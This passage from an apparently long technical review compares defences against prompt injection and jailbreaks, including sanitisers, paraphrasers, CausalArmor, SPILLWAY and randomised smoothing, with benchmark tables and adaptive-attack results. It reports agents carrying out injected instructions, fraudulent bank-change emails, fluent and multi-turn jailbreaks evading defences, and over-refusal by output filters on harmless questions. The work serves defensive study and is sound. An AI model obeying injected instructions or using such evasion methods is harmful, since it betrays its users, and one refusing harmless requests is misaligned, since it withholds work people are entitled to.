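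| Summary of a government report | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Summary of several news stories | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Next line of a program | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Which of 30 paragraphs matches a summary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Geng and colleagues suggest that DataFilter's training doesn't generalise well to long text. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but the performance gaps are too large to dismiss. Performance fell least on the two summarising tasks, which depend least on single details. It fell most on finding the right paragraph, perhaps because the filter had to reproduce 30 paragraphs without losing any or mixing up their numbers.

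PISanitizer did no measurable harm on clean documents because it removed very little, an average of 0.81 tokens from documents thousands of tokens long. When documents contained an injection, about a fifth of the tokens it deleted were harmless. Scores on most tasks barely changed, but the score for predicting the next line of a program fell from 0.42 on clean data to between 0.35 and 0.40. Geng and colleagues suspect that code is more sensitive to a few missing tokens.

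Encyclopedia articles and government reports rarely tell the reader to do anything. PISanitizer relies on that, and Geng and colleagues say that the data in a task generally wouldn't contain instructions. But the roofer's email does contain instructions, and a model told to obey it would probably attend most to the sentence about the payment. PISanitizer could then delete the account number along with the words around it.

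Geng and colleagues also ran PISanitizer on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents, where it cut the attack success rate from 37% to 2%. InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, because the tool results are fixed in advance and the agent never completes a real task, so the result doesn't show how many useful instructions PISanitizer would remove.

### A prompted model that cleans every tool result

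A developer can prompt a general-purpose model to act as a filter instead of training one. Bhagwatkar and colleagues placed such a model between an agent and its tools. The model receives each tool result, along with the user's request and the details of the tool call, and removes suspicious instructions from the result before the agent sees it.

They compared this sanitiser with simpler defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The figures are percentages.

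| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility, under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5 | 67.3 | 27.8 |
| Marking where tool results start and end | 71.7 | 55.6 | 41.7 |
| Limiting the agent to tools the task needs | 73.1 | 56.3 | 6.8 |
| Injection detector | 41.5 | 21.1 | 8.0 |
| Sanitiser | 74.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 |

The sanitiser stopped every attack and gave the highest utility under attack in the table. Without an attack, it lowered utility by 8.9 points, or about nine of the 97 tasks. The size of that loss is somewhat uncertain, because the reported margins of error are 5.3 points for the undefended agent and 5.8 for the defended one.

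The evidence is clearer on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where GPT-4o's utility fell from 72.8% to 64.3% with the sanitiser and both margins were below one point. Bhagwatkar and colleagues call this a slight drop in exchange for a much lower ASR, which fell from 68.8% to 16.3%. They report no loss of utility on a third benchmark, τ-bench. They also argue that the attacks in these benchmarks are too weak for an ASR of zero to be good evidence that the defence would stop a determined attacker.

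Repeating the user's request after each tool result did not reduce utility and halved the attack success rate. A developer who mainly worries about benign utility might prefer this defence, but more than a quarter of the attacks still worked.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a "minimiser", which removed private information from the agent's tool calls if the task didn't seem to need it. When there were no attacks, the minimiser reduced utility to 70.0% on its own and to 58.4% when combined with the sanitiser. The researchers found that the minimiser had removed details the tools needed.

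A model can paraphrase each tool result so that nothing in it reads like an order, instead of deleting the instructions. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *INFUSE* on agents that use the command line. The agent's own model rewrote each result as "neutral, factual information only" and was instructed to preserve code, file paths and numbers exactly.

On a set of tasks chosen because attacks on them often succeeded, paraphrasing reduced the average ASR across five models from 58.2% to 41.9%. The ASR rose by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B, but those increases could easily be due to chance, since each model had at most 200 runs and the paraphrased runs for these two covered only seven of the ten tasks. Still, paraphrasing clearly helped far less here than it did for Gemini's emails. An explicit warning to ignore instructions in the data, repeated after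 every result, reduced the average ASR to 14.3% without changing the data.

Rewriting an injected instruction in a neutral tone may make it sound even more like a normal step in the task. For example, "Add this key before release" might become "The release process requires this key to be added". In a separate analysis, Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often mistook injected instructions for requirements of the task and carried them out alongside the user's work.

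### Cleaning fewer results

A defence can try to leave harmless tool results unchanged by sanitising only those that a detector flags, but detectors can be very unreliable on long documents. In tests by Geng and colleagues, two of three detectors flagged every clean document, and the third missed between 50% and 99% of the injections, depending on the task. PromptLocate, a sanitiser that relies on one of the first two detectors, reduced the score on the task with 30 paragraphs from 1.00 to 0.27 even with no attack.

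CausalArmor, by Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, waits until the agent is about to do something risky, such as sending a message or changing a file. It then checks whether the user's request or a tool result is the main reason for that action. For a proposed action $Y$, a context $C$ and one part of the context $X$, the influence of that part is

$$\Delta_X(Y)=\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X),$$

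where $C\setminus X$ is the context with $X$ removed. A smaller model, such as Gemma-3-12B, computes these probabilities for the request and for each tool result. CausalArmor divides the influence by the number of tokens in $Y$, written $\bar\Delta$, and flags a tool result $S$ if

$$\bar\Delta_S>\bar\Delta_U-\tau,$$

where $U$ is the request and $\tau$ is a margin set by the developer. With $\tau=0$, it flags any result that influences the action more than the request does. A larger $\tau$ flags more results.

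If CausalArmor flags nothing, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, a language model cleans only the flagged results. This model is given the user's request and a description of the tool the agent wants to use, so it can look for text that would cause that action. CausalArmor also replaces the agent's later reasoning with a placeholder, because that reasoning might contain the attacker's plan. Then the agent decides again.

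Kim and colleagues report an attack success rate near zero on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and DoomArena, with utility and speed close to those of an undefended agent. On average, the user's request had the most influence in runs without attacks.

The average may hide tasks like the roofer's invoice. Without the email, the model would have to guess an eight-digit account number, which lowers the log-probability of the payment by about $8\ln 10\approx18.4$. Without the user's request, the model would still have the request for payment in the email, so the log-probability might fall by only 5. If the tool call is 40 tokens long, the influence per token is 0.46 for the email and 0.13 for the user's request, so CausalArmor flags the honest email. The sanitiser may still leave the email intact, since its input shows that the user asked for a payment, but the decision is as hard as it was for a sanitiser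 that cleans everything.

The same kind of task causes trouble for the paper's theoretical guarantee. In an episode of $T$ steps with $m$ possible harmful actions, the probability that the agent takes one of them is at most

$$T\,m\,e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how much less the cleaned data supports a harmful action than the right one. The other margin, $\beta$, measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action without any of the untrusted data, and the proof assumes $\beta$ is positive. But without the email, the agent has no reason to prefer the roofer's account to any other.

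SPILLWAY, by Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, cleans tool results with fixed rules and no model call. The rules delete text that imitates the markers of a new turn in the conversation. They also put a placeholder in place of

- text in the format that AgentDojo uses for its injections;
- text that talks to or about the agent and its task, or dictates a tool call;
- a claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number.

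When the rules find a sentence addressed to the agent, they remove that sentence and everything after it in the tool result, including any useful text.

SPILLWAY then checks where each action would send money or information. It allows a recipient that the user named or that a tool returned in a dedicated field, such as the sender of an email. An address or account number that appears only in the body of a message generally fails the check. Another model, the judge, can overrule some of these refusals if the user's request implies the recipient, but it cannot consider a recipient in text that the rules removed.

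The roofer's email would therefore reach the agent intact. The payment would fail the check at first, but the judge could then approve it. If the roofer had changed banks and said so in the email, the rules would remove the new account number, and the judge couldn't restore it. Businesses do change banks, but fraudsters also commonly make this claim to steal payments. In a test without the sanitiser, the judge approved a transfer to an attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

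Lim and colleagues tested three models in AgentDojo's four settings. Averaged over the twelve combinations, utility without attacks fell from 54.0% to 52.2%, utility under attack rose from 41.7% to 47.4%, and the attack success rate fell from 30.5% to zero. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how much of the drop in utility without attacks came from removing text.

The average loss is small, but individual settings had larger changes in both directions. In the Slack setting, utility without attacks fell for all three models, by 14.3 points for two of them. In the banking setting, it rose by 18.7 points for one model. Each setting has at most 40 tasks and Lim and colleagues ran each combination once, so some of this is noise. The Slack losses may also come from the check on recipients, which always blocks adding a new member to a channel or workspace if the name appears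 only in a tool result.

One rule was written for AgentDojo's own injection format, so an attack success rate of zero on that format is less impressive. But the recipient check doesn't depend on that rule, and it stopped every attack on one model even with the sanitiser switched off. Adding the sanitiser raised that model's utility under attack by 10.5 points in the Slack setting and 10.0 points in the travel setting, because the agent no longer read the injected instructions and so stopped proposing actions that the check would refuse.

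### Missing content and unfamiliar form

Sanitised data may contain a placeholder or end abruptly, and some of the lost utility could come from these oddities. The evidence suggests that missing content accounts for more of the loss.

PISanitizer normally finds tokens to delete by instructing a model to obey the text. Geng and colleagues also tried giving the model the user's question instead, while keeping the same deletion method. With no attack, the score on multi-document question answering fell from 0.59 to 0.42. They explain that the model attended to the tokens it needed to answer the question, so PISanitizer deleted them.

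*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. It studies attacks in which planted text contains no instruction but imitates the layout of the data, so that a model might mistake part of a comment for the name of the comment's author. The layout depends on delimiters, the quotation marks, brackets and other characters that separate fields. One defence strips these characters from every field an outsider could have written.

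Web addresses and file paths use some of the same characters. If a shared document gives a file's location, stripping the brackets changes it:

> Original: /reports/{q3}/budget[final].csv
>
> Stripped: /reports/q3/budgetfinal.csv

The stripped path looks perfectly normal, perhaps more so than the original, but the agent won't find a file there.

Choi and colleagues compared stripping with a defence that adds six random characters to field names, changing "name" to something like "name_f7x9k2", so that an attacker can't easily guess them. For web pages, the defence randomises the labels of buttons and other elements. This makes the data's format less familiar but leaves the contents of every field unchanged. The table gives the percentage of questions about harmless data that each model answered correctly.

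| Model | JSON, no defence | JSON, random names | JSON, stripped | Web pages, no defence | Web pages, random labels | Web pages, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 83.9 | 67.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.0 | 83.9 | 70.5 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2 | 74.1 | 71.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 70.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.8 |
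| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.8 | 83.9 | 69.6 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9 | 83.9 | 72.3 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 80.6 |

Random labels did not reduce accuracy on web pages, while stripping reduced it by 17 to 31 points. On JSON data, random names changed accuracy by less than a point for four of the models, but the two Claude models lost 5.3 and 7.1 points. Some of that loss may come from an extra instruction to trust only fields with the right ending. Stripping lowered accuracy more for every model, by 10 to 17 points.

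A few random characters in a field name change its form only slightly, so this doesn't rule out larger losses from stranger text. Choi and colleagues also marked answers against the original text, so a model that copied a stripped web address perfectly would still have been marked wrong. This is fair, because the address no longer leads to the right page.

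## Protection left against fluent attacks and informed attackers

A perplexity filter catches most gibberish suffixes without changing anyone's prompt, so a rewriter's worse performance on benign prompts is justified only if it stops attacks that the filter misses. These include fluent attacks and attacks by people who know which defence they face and prepare for it.

### Preserving the meaning of an attack

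To keep harmless prompts useful, a rewriter has to preserve their meaning, and it will then tend to preserve a fluent attack as well.

Suppose a target model decides whether to comply based only on a prompt's meaning, and the rewriter $T$ preserves the meaning of every prompt $x$. The model then complies with $T(x)$ exactly when it complies with $x$, so the defence has no effect. Protection can come only from the model's sensitivity to wording, which token-level attacks exploit, or from the rewriter changing the meaning.

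Changing a prompt's meaning can help against fluent attacks, many of which put a frame around a harmful request, such as a story or an invented authority. A rewriter could drop the frame and pass on the bare request, which a model with safety training will usually refuse. Ji and colleagues suggest that summarising works better than spelling correction against PAIR because it can remove the fictional setting. But in the example they print, Vicuna's summary of a PAIR prompt kept both the fictional setting and an instruction about how the answer should begin.

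*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) describes a summariser fine-tuned on persuasive prompts to recover the plain question behind them. In a separate test, it countered all 77 jailbreak templates, although it was not trained on that kind of attack. The paper also warns that a summariser trained only on attacks would turn every harmless prompt into a harmful question. The training data must therefore include harmless prompts, and the summariser then has to learn which framing to keep.

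Ordinary users also need the framing that a rewriter may remove. A novelist might ask what a pathologist in her detective story would notice about a victim who hadn't drowned. Without the story, the model sees only a question about drowned bodies and lists medical signs instead of offering material for a scene. A nurse who mentions her job when she asks about overdoses gives the model a reason to answer, so removing that detail makes a refusal more likely. Neither the rewriter nor the target model can check whether she is a nurse.

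SemanticSmooth's trained policy is meant to avoid the conflict by rewriting suspicious prompts more heavily than others. This only works if the policy can detect fluent attacks.

### Six defences against public jailbreaks

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences with 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and collected 13,800 records. They define a semantic jailbreak as a prompt that reads as ordinary text and that removing any one short passage would not disarm. Before looking at the results, they wrote down how each defence should fail if its assumptions didn't hold for such prompts.

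Three of the six defences rewrite the input. SmoothLLM used ten copies with 10% of characters swapped, self-denoised smoothing used seven copies with 30% of tokens masked and refilled, and SemanticSmooth used seven reworded copies. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Self-denoised smoothing | SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 28 | 62.5 |
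| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 36 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 10.66 | 16.00 |

With SemanticSmooth, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 2.67 points higher than with no defence. Without a defence, four of the models refused all 100 prompts, so no rewriter could have lowered their ASR, and the means mostly reflect Granite and Phi-4. On those two models, 40% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 43.5% with SmoothLLM, 47% with SemanticSmooth and 32% with self-denoised smoothing.

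The increase under SemanticSmooth may be chance. A standard test on the published counts, 80 successes in 600 runs against 192 in 1,200, gives $p\approx0.14$. The audit's other figures are noisy too. With a perplexity filter, Gemma's ASR rose from 0% to 5%, but a filter doesn't change the prompts it lets through, so that rise must come from random variation between runs or from the judge, Llama Guard 3. It is safer to conclude that SemanticSmooth failed to help than that it did harm, because a large protective effect would have shown up even in data this noisy.

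The perplexity check never flagged a prompt in 3,000 records, although a second rule, based on a ratio of tokens, filtered 27% of them. A perplexity filter therefore misses these attacks, and a rewriter would have to stop them to be worth adding.

SmoothLLM's failure is unsurprising, because its formula predicts protection only against attacks that break after a few character changes. A role-playing prompt is still recognisable with a tenth of its letters wrong, and voting over ten copies doesn't help if the attack works on all of them.

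On Phi-4, the character edits apparently made matters worse, raising the ASR by 14 points ($p\approx0.03$). Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise leaves the request readable but changes the surface form that the model learned to refuse. That would be a distribution shift in safety training, consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding that SmoothLLM turned some safe replies to plain harmful requests into harmful ones. The Phi-4 result alone is weak statistical evidence, because the audit compared 30 pairs of model and defence without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one or two results like this would be unsurprising. Pratap and colleagues propose a better test, which is to add more noise and see whether the harm to borderline models grows.

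Self-denoised smoothing halved Granite's attack success rate (ASR) ($p<0.001$), which is the clearest evidence in the audit that rewriting can stop fluent attacks. It also raised Phi-4's ASR by 12 points, though that could be chance ($p\approx0.064$). Pratap and colleagues argue that a model asked to fill the gaps fluently will rebuild the attack, because the visible 70% of a role-playing prompt largely determines the rest. They think Granite did better because masking sometimes removed enough of the role-play to stop the attack. Developers could not have used these results to predict whether smoothing would raise or lower a given model's ASR. Of the 600 runs, 43 ended in errors, which adds some uncertainty.

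With SemanticSmooth, the copies of a prompt tended to be either all safe or all jailbroken, so voting made little difference. Pratap and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase sometimes even helps the attacker by restating the request in a form the model hasn't learned to refuse. But they may have tested a weak version of the defence. They included only defences that run without fine-tuning, so they probably left out the trained policy. In Ji and colleagues' own tests on Vicuna, that policy had more than halved PAIR's ASR compared with a random mix of rewritings.

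The audit is a preprint with a small set of prompts, none of them written to beat these defences. The last limitation makes the failures more serious, since attackers who adapted to the defences would presumably do at least as well.

It also didn't measure how the defences affect harmless inputs. Pratap and colleagues mention one exception, a 15.1% false-positive rate for a conversation monitor, but this seems to count alarms on failed attacks, not on harmless conversations. Evidence of the effect has to come from other studies. For example, Hase and colleagues tested SmoothLLM with the same settings and found a large loss of answer quality on an older model.

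Attackers can also spread a request over several turns. With only the monitor in place, 75.7% of four-turn attacks succeeded on DeepSeek and 21% on Gemma, although both models had refused every single-turn prompt. Pratap and colleagues didn't test the rewriters on these attacks. Each turn can be harmless by itself, so a rewriter that handles one message at a time would have little to remove.

### Attackers who know about the defence

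A test with informed attackers needs a clear way to tell whether an attack worked. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) avoids arguments about what counts as harmful by forbidding one harmless word, "purple". A defence fails if the model's output contains it.

They fine-tuned three small models of that period not to produce the word and had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached them. The attackers knew everything about the system, including the models' weights. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the defended model avoided the word.

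| Model | Natural prompts | GCG suffixes | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100 | 100 | 10.2 |
| Vicuna | 100 | 100 | 37.5 |
| Llama-2-chat | 100 | 99.6 | 17.9 |

Without the paraphraser, the fine-tuned models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time against the GCG suffixes. Most of the paraphraser's seemingly near-complete protection disappeared once attackers took it into account. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how much the paraphraser hurt ordinary answers. They only discarded defended models that had obviously broken down, for instance by producing gibberish.

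They blame the position of the defence. A paraphraser acts on the input, but the developer wants to prevent a particular output, and attackers can look for inputs that get past the paraphraser and still produce that output. A program that searches each reply for "purple" would solve this problem completely.

Real harms have no such keyword, and an output filter can make a model much less useful if its definition of harm is wrong. When Kim and colleagues filtered Llama-2-chat's answers with a classifier from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, it rejected 64.3% of the answers to SQuAD, a set of harmless reading-comprehension questions, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%.

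Paraphrasing did little better against informed attackers in prompt injection. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the outside text in tool results before two small agents read it, and ran 100 attack cases on each agent. Attack strings optimised with no defence in mind succeeded in 53% of cases on a Vicuna-7B agent and 8% on a Llama-3-8B agent. Strings prepared with full knowledge of the paraphraser succeeded in 79% and 54%. With no defence, plain injected instructions without an attack string succeeded in 56% and 9%. Zhan and colleagues didn't check how paraphrasing affected harmless tool results, and they tested each defence separately, so a combination might work better.

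### When randomness stalls the search

Random rewriting seems to protect against informed attackers far better than paraphrasing does. Chen and colleagues attacked three models of seven or eight billion parameters with full knowledge of each defence, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. They counted a model as robust on a request if its reply contained a refusal phrase. The figures are percentages.

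| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety text, three kinds | 0 | 0–2 | 0 |
| SmoothLLM | 62 | 68 | 64 |
| Random token replacement | 82 | 86 | 82 |
| Random masking | 86 | 88 | 80 |

The filter and the safety text are deterministic, while the other three defences treat the same prompt differently every time. Chen and colleagues think this randomness made good attacks harder to find but no less effective, so they don't take the higher figures as evidence of safety.

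An automated attack improves a string by making small changes and keeping the ones that bring it closer to success. In a simplified case, suppose that one candidate string works on 10% of randomly edited copies and another on 12%. Before the gap is twice its standard error, the attacker has to run each string about

$$\frac{4\,(0.10\times0.90+0.12\times0.88)}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}960$$

times. An attacker who runs each string once is close to guessing which is better, and the search makes little progress. The second string is still the better attack, and someone with more patience or a better search method could find it.

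A failed attack therefore sets only an upper limit on robustness. SmoothLLM's true robustness on Vicuna could be anywhere from 0% to 62%. Chen and colleagues' certificates don't raise the lower limit, because they cover far fewer tokens than the 20-token suffix used in these attacks.

Chen and colleagues argue that the true figures are low because 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so a safety detector ought to change its verdict. This is convincing for detectors, but less so for the table, which covers models that answer requests. An attacker gains nothing by making the request harmless if the model then gives a harmless answer. The keyword judge may also have counted some confused replies as refusals.

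The history of the perplexity filter is a better reason for caution. In 2023, Jain and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of the filter and found that the optimisers of the time couldn't produce a suffix that was both effective and fluent enough to pass. A newer attack by Chen and colleagues succeeded 99.3% of the time against the same kind of filter on Llama-3-8B. A shorter version of that attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when the search took the filter into account and 8.0% when it ignored it, so someone who had run only the weaker search would have reported 92% robustness.

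Image defences had a similar history. Jain and colleagues describe purifiers that stalled the attacker's optimiser until later attacks changed the optimisation. They also mention one purifier that nobody had yet broken, though other researchers suspected that attacking it merely took too much computation. Kang and colleagues published an attack on diffusion purifiers in the same year.

Developers continue to propose randomised defences. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes one that randomly damages several copies of a prompt and then repairs them, and claims remarkable protection even against adaptive attacks. That claim needs testing with an attack designed to cope with randomness. A repair step good enough to restore an ordinary request might also restore a fluent attack, as Pratap and colleagues argue about self-denoised smoothing.

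### Attackers with less access

Many real attackers have neither the model's weights nor a description of its defences. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason that a defence with robustness near 0% in their tests can still be useful in practice.

In 2023, Jain and colleagues called robustness against a fully informed attacker "only an aspirational goal". Someone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training by fine-tuning, so they have little reason to attack it with clever prompts. Jain and colleagues also estimated that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. Because attacks already need so much computation, a defence that multiplies the amount may make them impractical for many people.

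The argument about weights works well for jailbreaks but less well for prompt injection, where the attacker wants to control somebody else's assistant. Fine-tuning a private copy doesn't give the attacker that control, but if the assistant runs on an open-weight model, the attacker can practise attacks on the copy.

The increase in the attacker's work can also be modest. Against IBProtector, the trained masking defence, PAIR needed two to three times as many rounds on Vicuna but still succeeded on about half of the requests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve other defences, most with success rates above 90%. They argue that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in a day.

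Adapting an attack to a defence can weaken the attack. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filtering system that compares prompts with known jailbreaks. When the researchers reworded 1,440 jailbreaks to look less like known ones, 1.4% succeeded, compared with 4.9% of the originals. They suggest that the rewording removed some of what made the attacks work. However, they reworded the prompts only to get past the comparison, and an attacker who also checked that each prompt still worked would probably do better.

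Making attack prompts harder to find by search only deters people who have to search for them. The prompts in Pratap and colleagues' audit were already public, so anyone could have copied one and tried it on a defended model.

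## Separating distribution shift from lost information, and reducing both

Accuracy on harmless prompts can fall because a rewriter removed something the model needed or because it made the prompt's form unfamiliar, so a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show distribution shift. If details are missing, the developer needs a more careful rewriter, but if the prompt is complete and only looks unfamiliar, training the target model on similar text may help.

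### Sorting the rewritten prompts

A developer can check whether each rewritten prompt still determines the right answer, then measure the loss separately for prompts that do and prompts that don't.

In an invented example, a model answers 800 of 1,000 harmless questions correctly before rewriting and 700 after, a loss of 10 percentage points. Sixty of the rewritten prompts no longer contain the question, and the model had answered 48 of those correctly before rewriting.

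| Rewritten prompts | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Share of the 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question intact | 940 | 752 | 700 | 5.2 |
| Question lost | 60 | 48 | 0 | 4.8 |

Lost information explains 4.8 points. The other 5.2 could come from unfamiliar form, changed emphasis (such as a condition moved from the start of the prompt to the end), or chance.

The table assumes that the model got none of the 60 damaged questions right. If each question had four options, the model would get about 15 right by guessing. Lost information would then explain only 3.3 points, and 6.7 would remain.

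Whoever sorts the prompts shouldn't see the target model's answers, because a wrong answer could bias them towards deciding that the prompt was damaged. A developer could use the procedure from *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which was built to find paraphrases that kept the exact meaning of benchmark questions. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each candidate asked for the same information as the original, and a smaller model judged whether each version implied the other. People then compared about 1,250 of the pairs that passed both checks and agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

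Faghih and colleagues discarded the paraphrases that failed. A developer testing a defence has to keep them, because they show how often the rewriter loses information.

Even a few sorting errors matter. Suppose the check in the invented example had wrongly passed 20 damaged prompts, 16 of which the model had answered correctly before rewriting. Up to 1.6 of the 5.2 points would then come from lost information that the developer had attributed to another cause.

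The test also doesn't require a paraphrase to have exactly the same meaning as the original. A paraphrase may drop the user's reason for asking and still determine the answer. Open-ended requests are harder to sort because they have no single right answer, so the developer has to list their requirements, such as a word limit or a reference number, and check each one.

### How much equivalent wordings differ

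Some of the 5.2 points would probably appear with any rewording, even a faithful one. Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models several equivalent versions of each question from four benchmarks, with random sampling switched off so that only the wording varied. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3.

Individual answers were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original questions and when each question took its most common grade across all the wordings. The grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) still differed between the two on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

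On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, all 13 models scored lower on average across the paraphrases than on the original wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. If the differences had been random, some models would have improved. Perhaps a few of the paraphrases had lost information despite the checks, although Faghih and colleagues say stricter checking didn't change their conclusions.

Another possibility is that the models had seen the original questions in training. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, suspect this for older benchmarks, though the trend they found with a benchmark's age wasn't statistically significant. If they are right, rewriting a benchmark question moves it away from text the model has memorised. This distribution shift would rarely affect real users, who write their own questions,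 so benchmarks would overstate how much rewriting harms performance.

To allow for this, a developer can use paraphrases checked for equivalence to the original inputs as a baseline. If those paraphrases alone lowered the score by 4 points in the invented example, only about 1.2 of the 5.2 points would be specific to the defence.

Other measurements suggest that the baseline can be large. Lunardi and colleagues gave 34 models five paraphrases of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks. On average, 15–30% of questions got more than one answer across the six wordings. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, 28 models scored higher with the original wording than with random mixtures of wordings, five scored about the same and one scored lower. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports losses of 6 to 10 points for two 7-billion-parameter models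 on school science questions.

Lunardi and colleagues didn't check their paraphrases by hand. They point out that the first and fifth paraphrases gave the same average accuracy, 54%, but two equally damaged paraphrases would also score the same. Some of the variation they found may therefore come from lost information.

The models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier. Faghih and colleagues found that larger models and models that reason at length before answering were steadier, so the baseline may be smaller for current models. A developer would have to measure it for the model they use.

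Chance is easier to rule out if the developer counts changes in both directions. The net loss of 52 answers among the intact prompts might consist of 110 answers that became wrong and 58 that became right. If each changed answer were equally likely to become wrong or right, the standard error of the net change would be $\sqrt{110+58}\approx13$ answers. A loss of 52 is four times that, so chance is a poor explanation. With a tenth as many prompts and the same rates, the loss would be only 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

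### A rewriter told to copy

Some of the losses a rewriter causes have nothing to do with rewording. To measure them, a developer can keep the same rewriting model, length limit and formatting, but instruct the model to copy each prompt exactly. Any loss beyond the usual variation between runs then comes from prompts being cut short, or from the model refusing to repeat a sensitive question or answering the prompt instead of copying it. Jain and colleagues could have used this test to separate the effect of their 100-token cap from that of rewording.

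If unfamiliar form causes the accuracy loss that remains among intact prompts, accuracy should fall most on the prompts whose perplexity rose most. This pattern would be only indirect evidence, because heavily edited prompts are also the most likely to have lost a detail that the sorting missed. Better evidence comes from changing the form while holding the information fixed. The retokenisation tests did this, and the comparison of fillers for masked words was an attempt to do so.

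### Measuring drift in the model's predictions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can reveal changes in a model's predictions that don't alter the final answer. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how training a model to resist prompt injection affects its replies to harmless questions. They selected 500 questions that Gemma-4-12B had answered correctly from four benchmarks, leaving out any that might draw a refusal. They recorded the model's answers before this training, then fed each answer, token by token, to the original and trained models and compared their predictions for every next token.

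All the training runs used the same 5,000 examples of agents at work, but their objectives differed:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed target replies, gave an average divergence of 0.044 from the original model to the trained one and 0.055 in the other direction.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another, gave 0.029 and 0.030.
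- Self-distillation, which trains a model to reproduce its own earlier predictions, gave 0.001 both ways. The model's most probable next token stayed the same at 99.3% of positions.

To apply this protocol to rewriting, a developer would keep the model fixed and change the prompt. The drift measure would be much like the KL term that Liu and colleagues used to train IBProtector, but averaged over the tokens of the model's own answer to the original prompt instead of summed over a given expected answer. The developer would calculate drift separately for intact and damaged prompts and compare both with the drift from equivalent paraphrases.

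The average divergence can hide a lost detail, as perplexity can. If a rewriter drops "14 March" from a request for a notice, the predictions diverge sharply only where the answer first gives the date, because after that the model can copy it from the answer. The developer should also check the largest divergence at any one token.

A model can drift without giving worse answers, for example by beginning with "Certainly" instead of "Sure". Dhouib and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish that drift reduces utility, and their benchmark results are mixed. SecAlign++, a defence that uses DPO, lowered Gemma's utility on AgentDojo from 84.5% to 77.3% when there was no attack, but raised its score on WorkBench, a set of office tasks, from 55.9 to 66.0.

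### USEBench

Few studies measure answer quality, protection and over-refusal together. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measures all three with a benchmark called USEBench. Its seven models, which range from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, are now old.

To measure utility, they asked the model ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and told it to consider every option and answer in a set format. To test safety, they applied six kinds of jailbreak to 520 harmful requests. To test over-refusal, they used 500 requests that sound harmful but aren't clearly so, such as how to kill a mosquito. Half of these were labelled harmless in the source data and half controversial.

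Their USEIndex combines the results. If $A$ is accuracy, $S$ the attack success rate and $R$ the share of the harmful-sounding requests that the model refuses, the index is

$$\sqrt[3]{A\,(1-S)\,(1-R)}.$$

A geometric mean falls steeply if any of the three factors is close to zero, so a defence can't get a high score by refusing everything.

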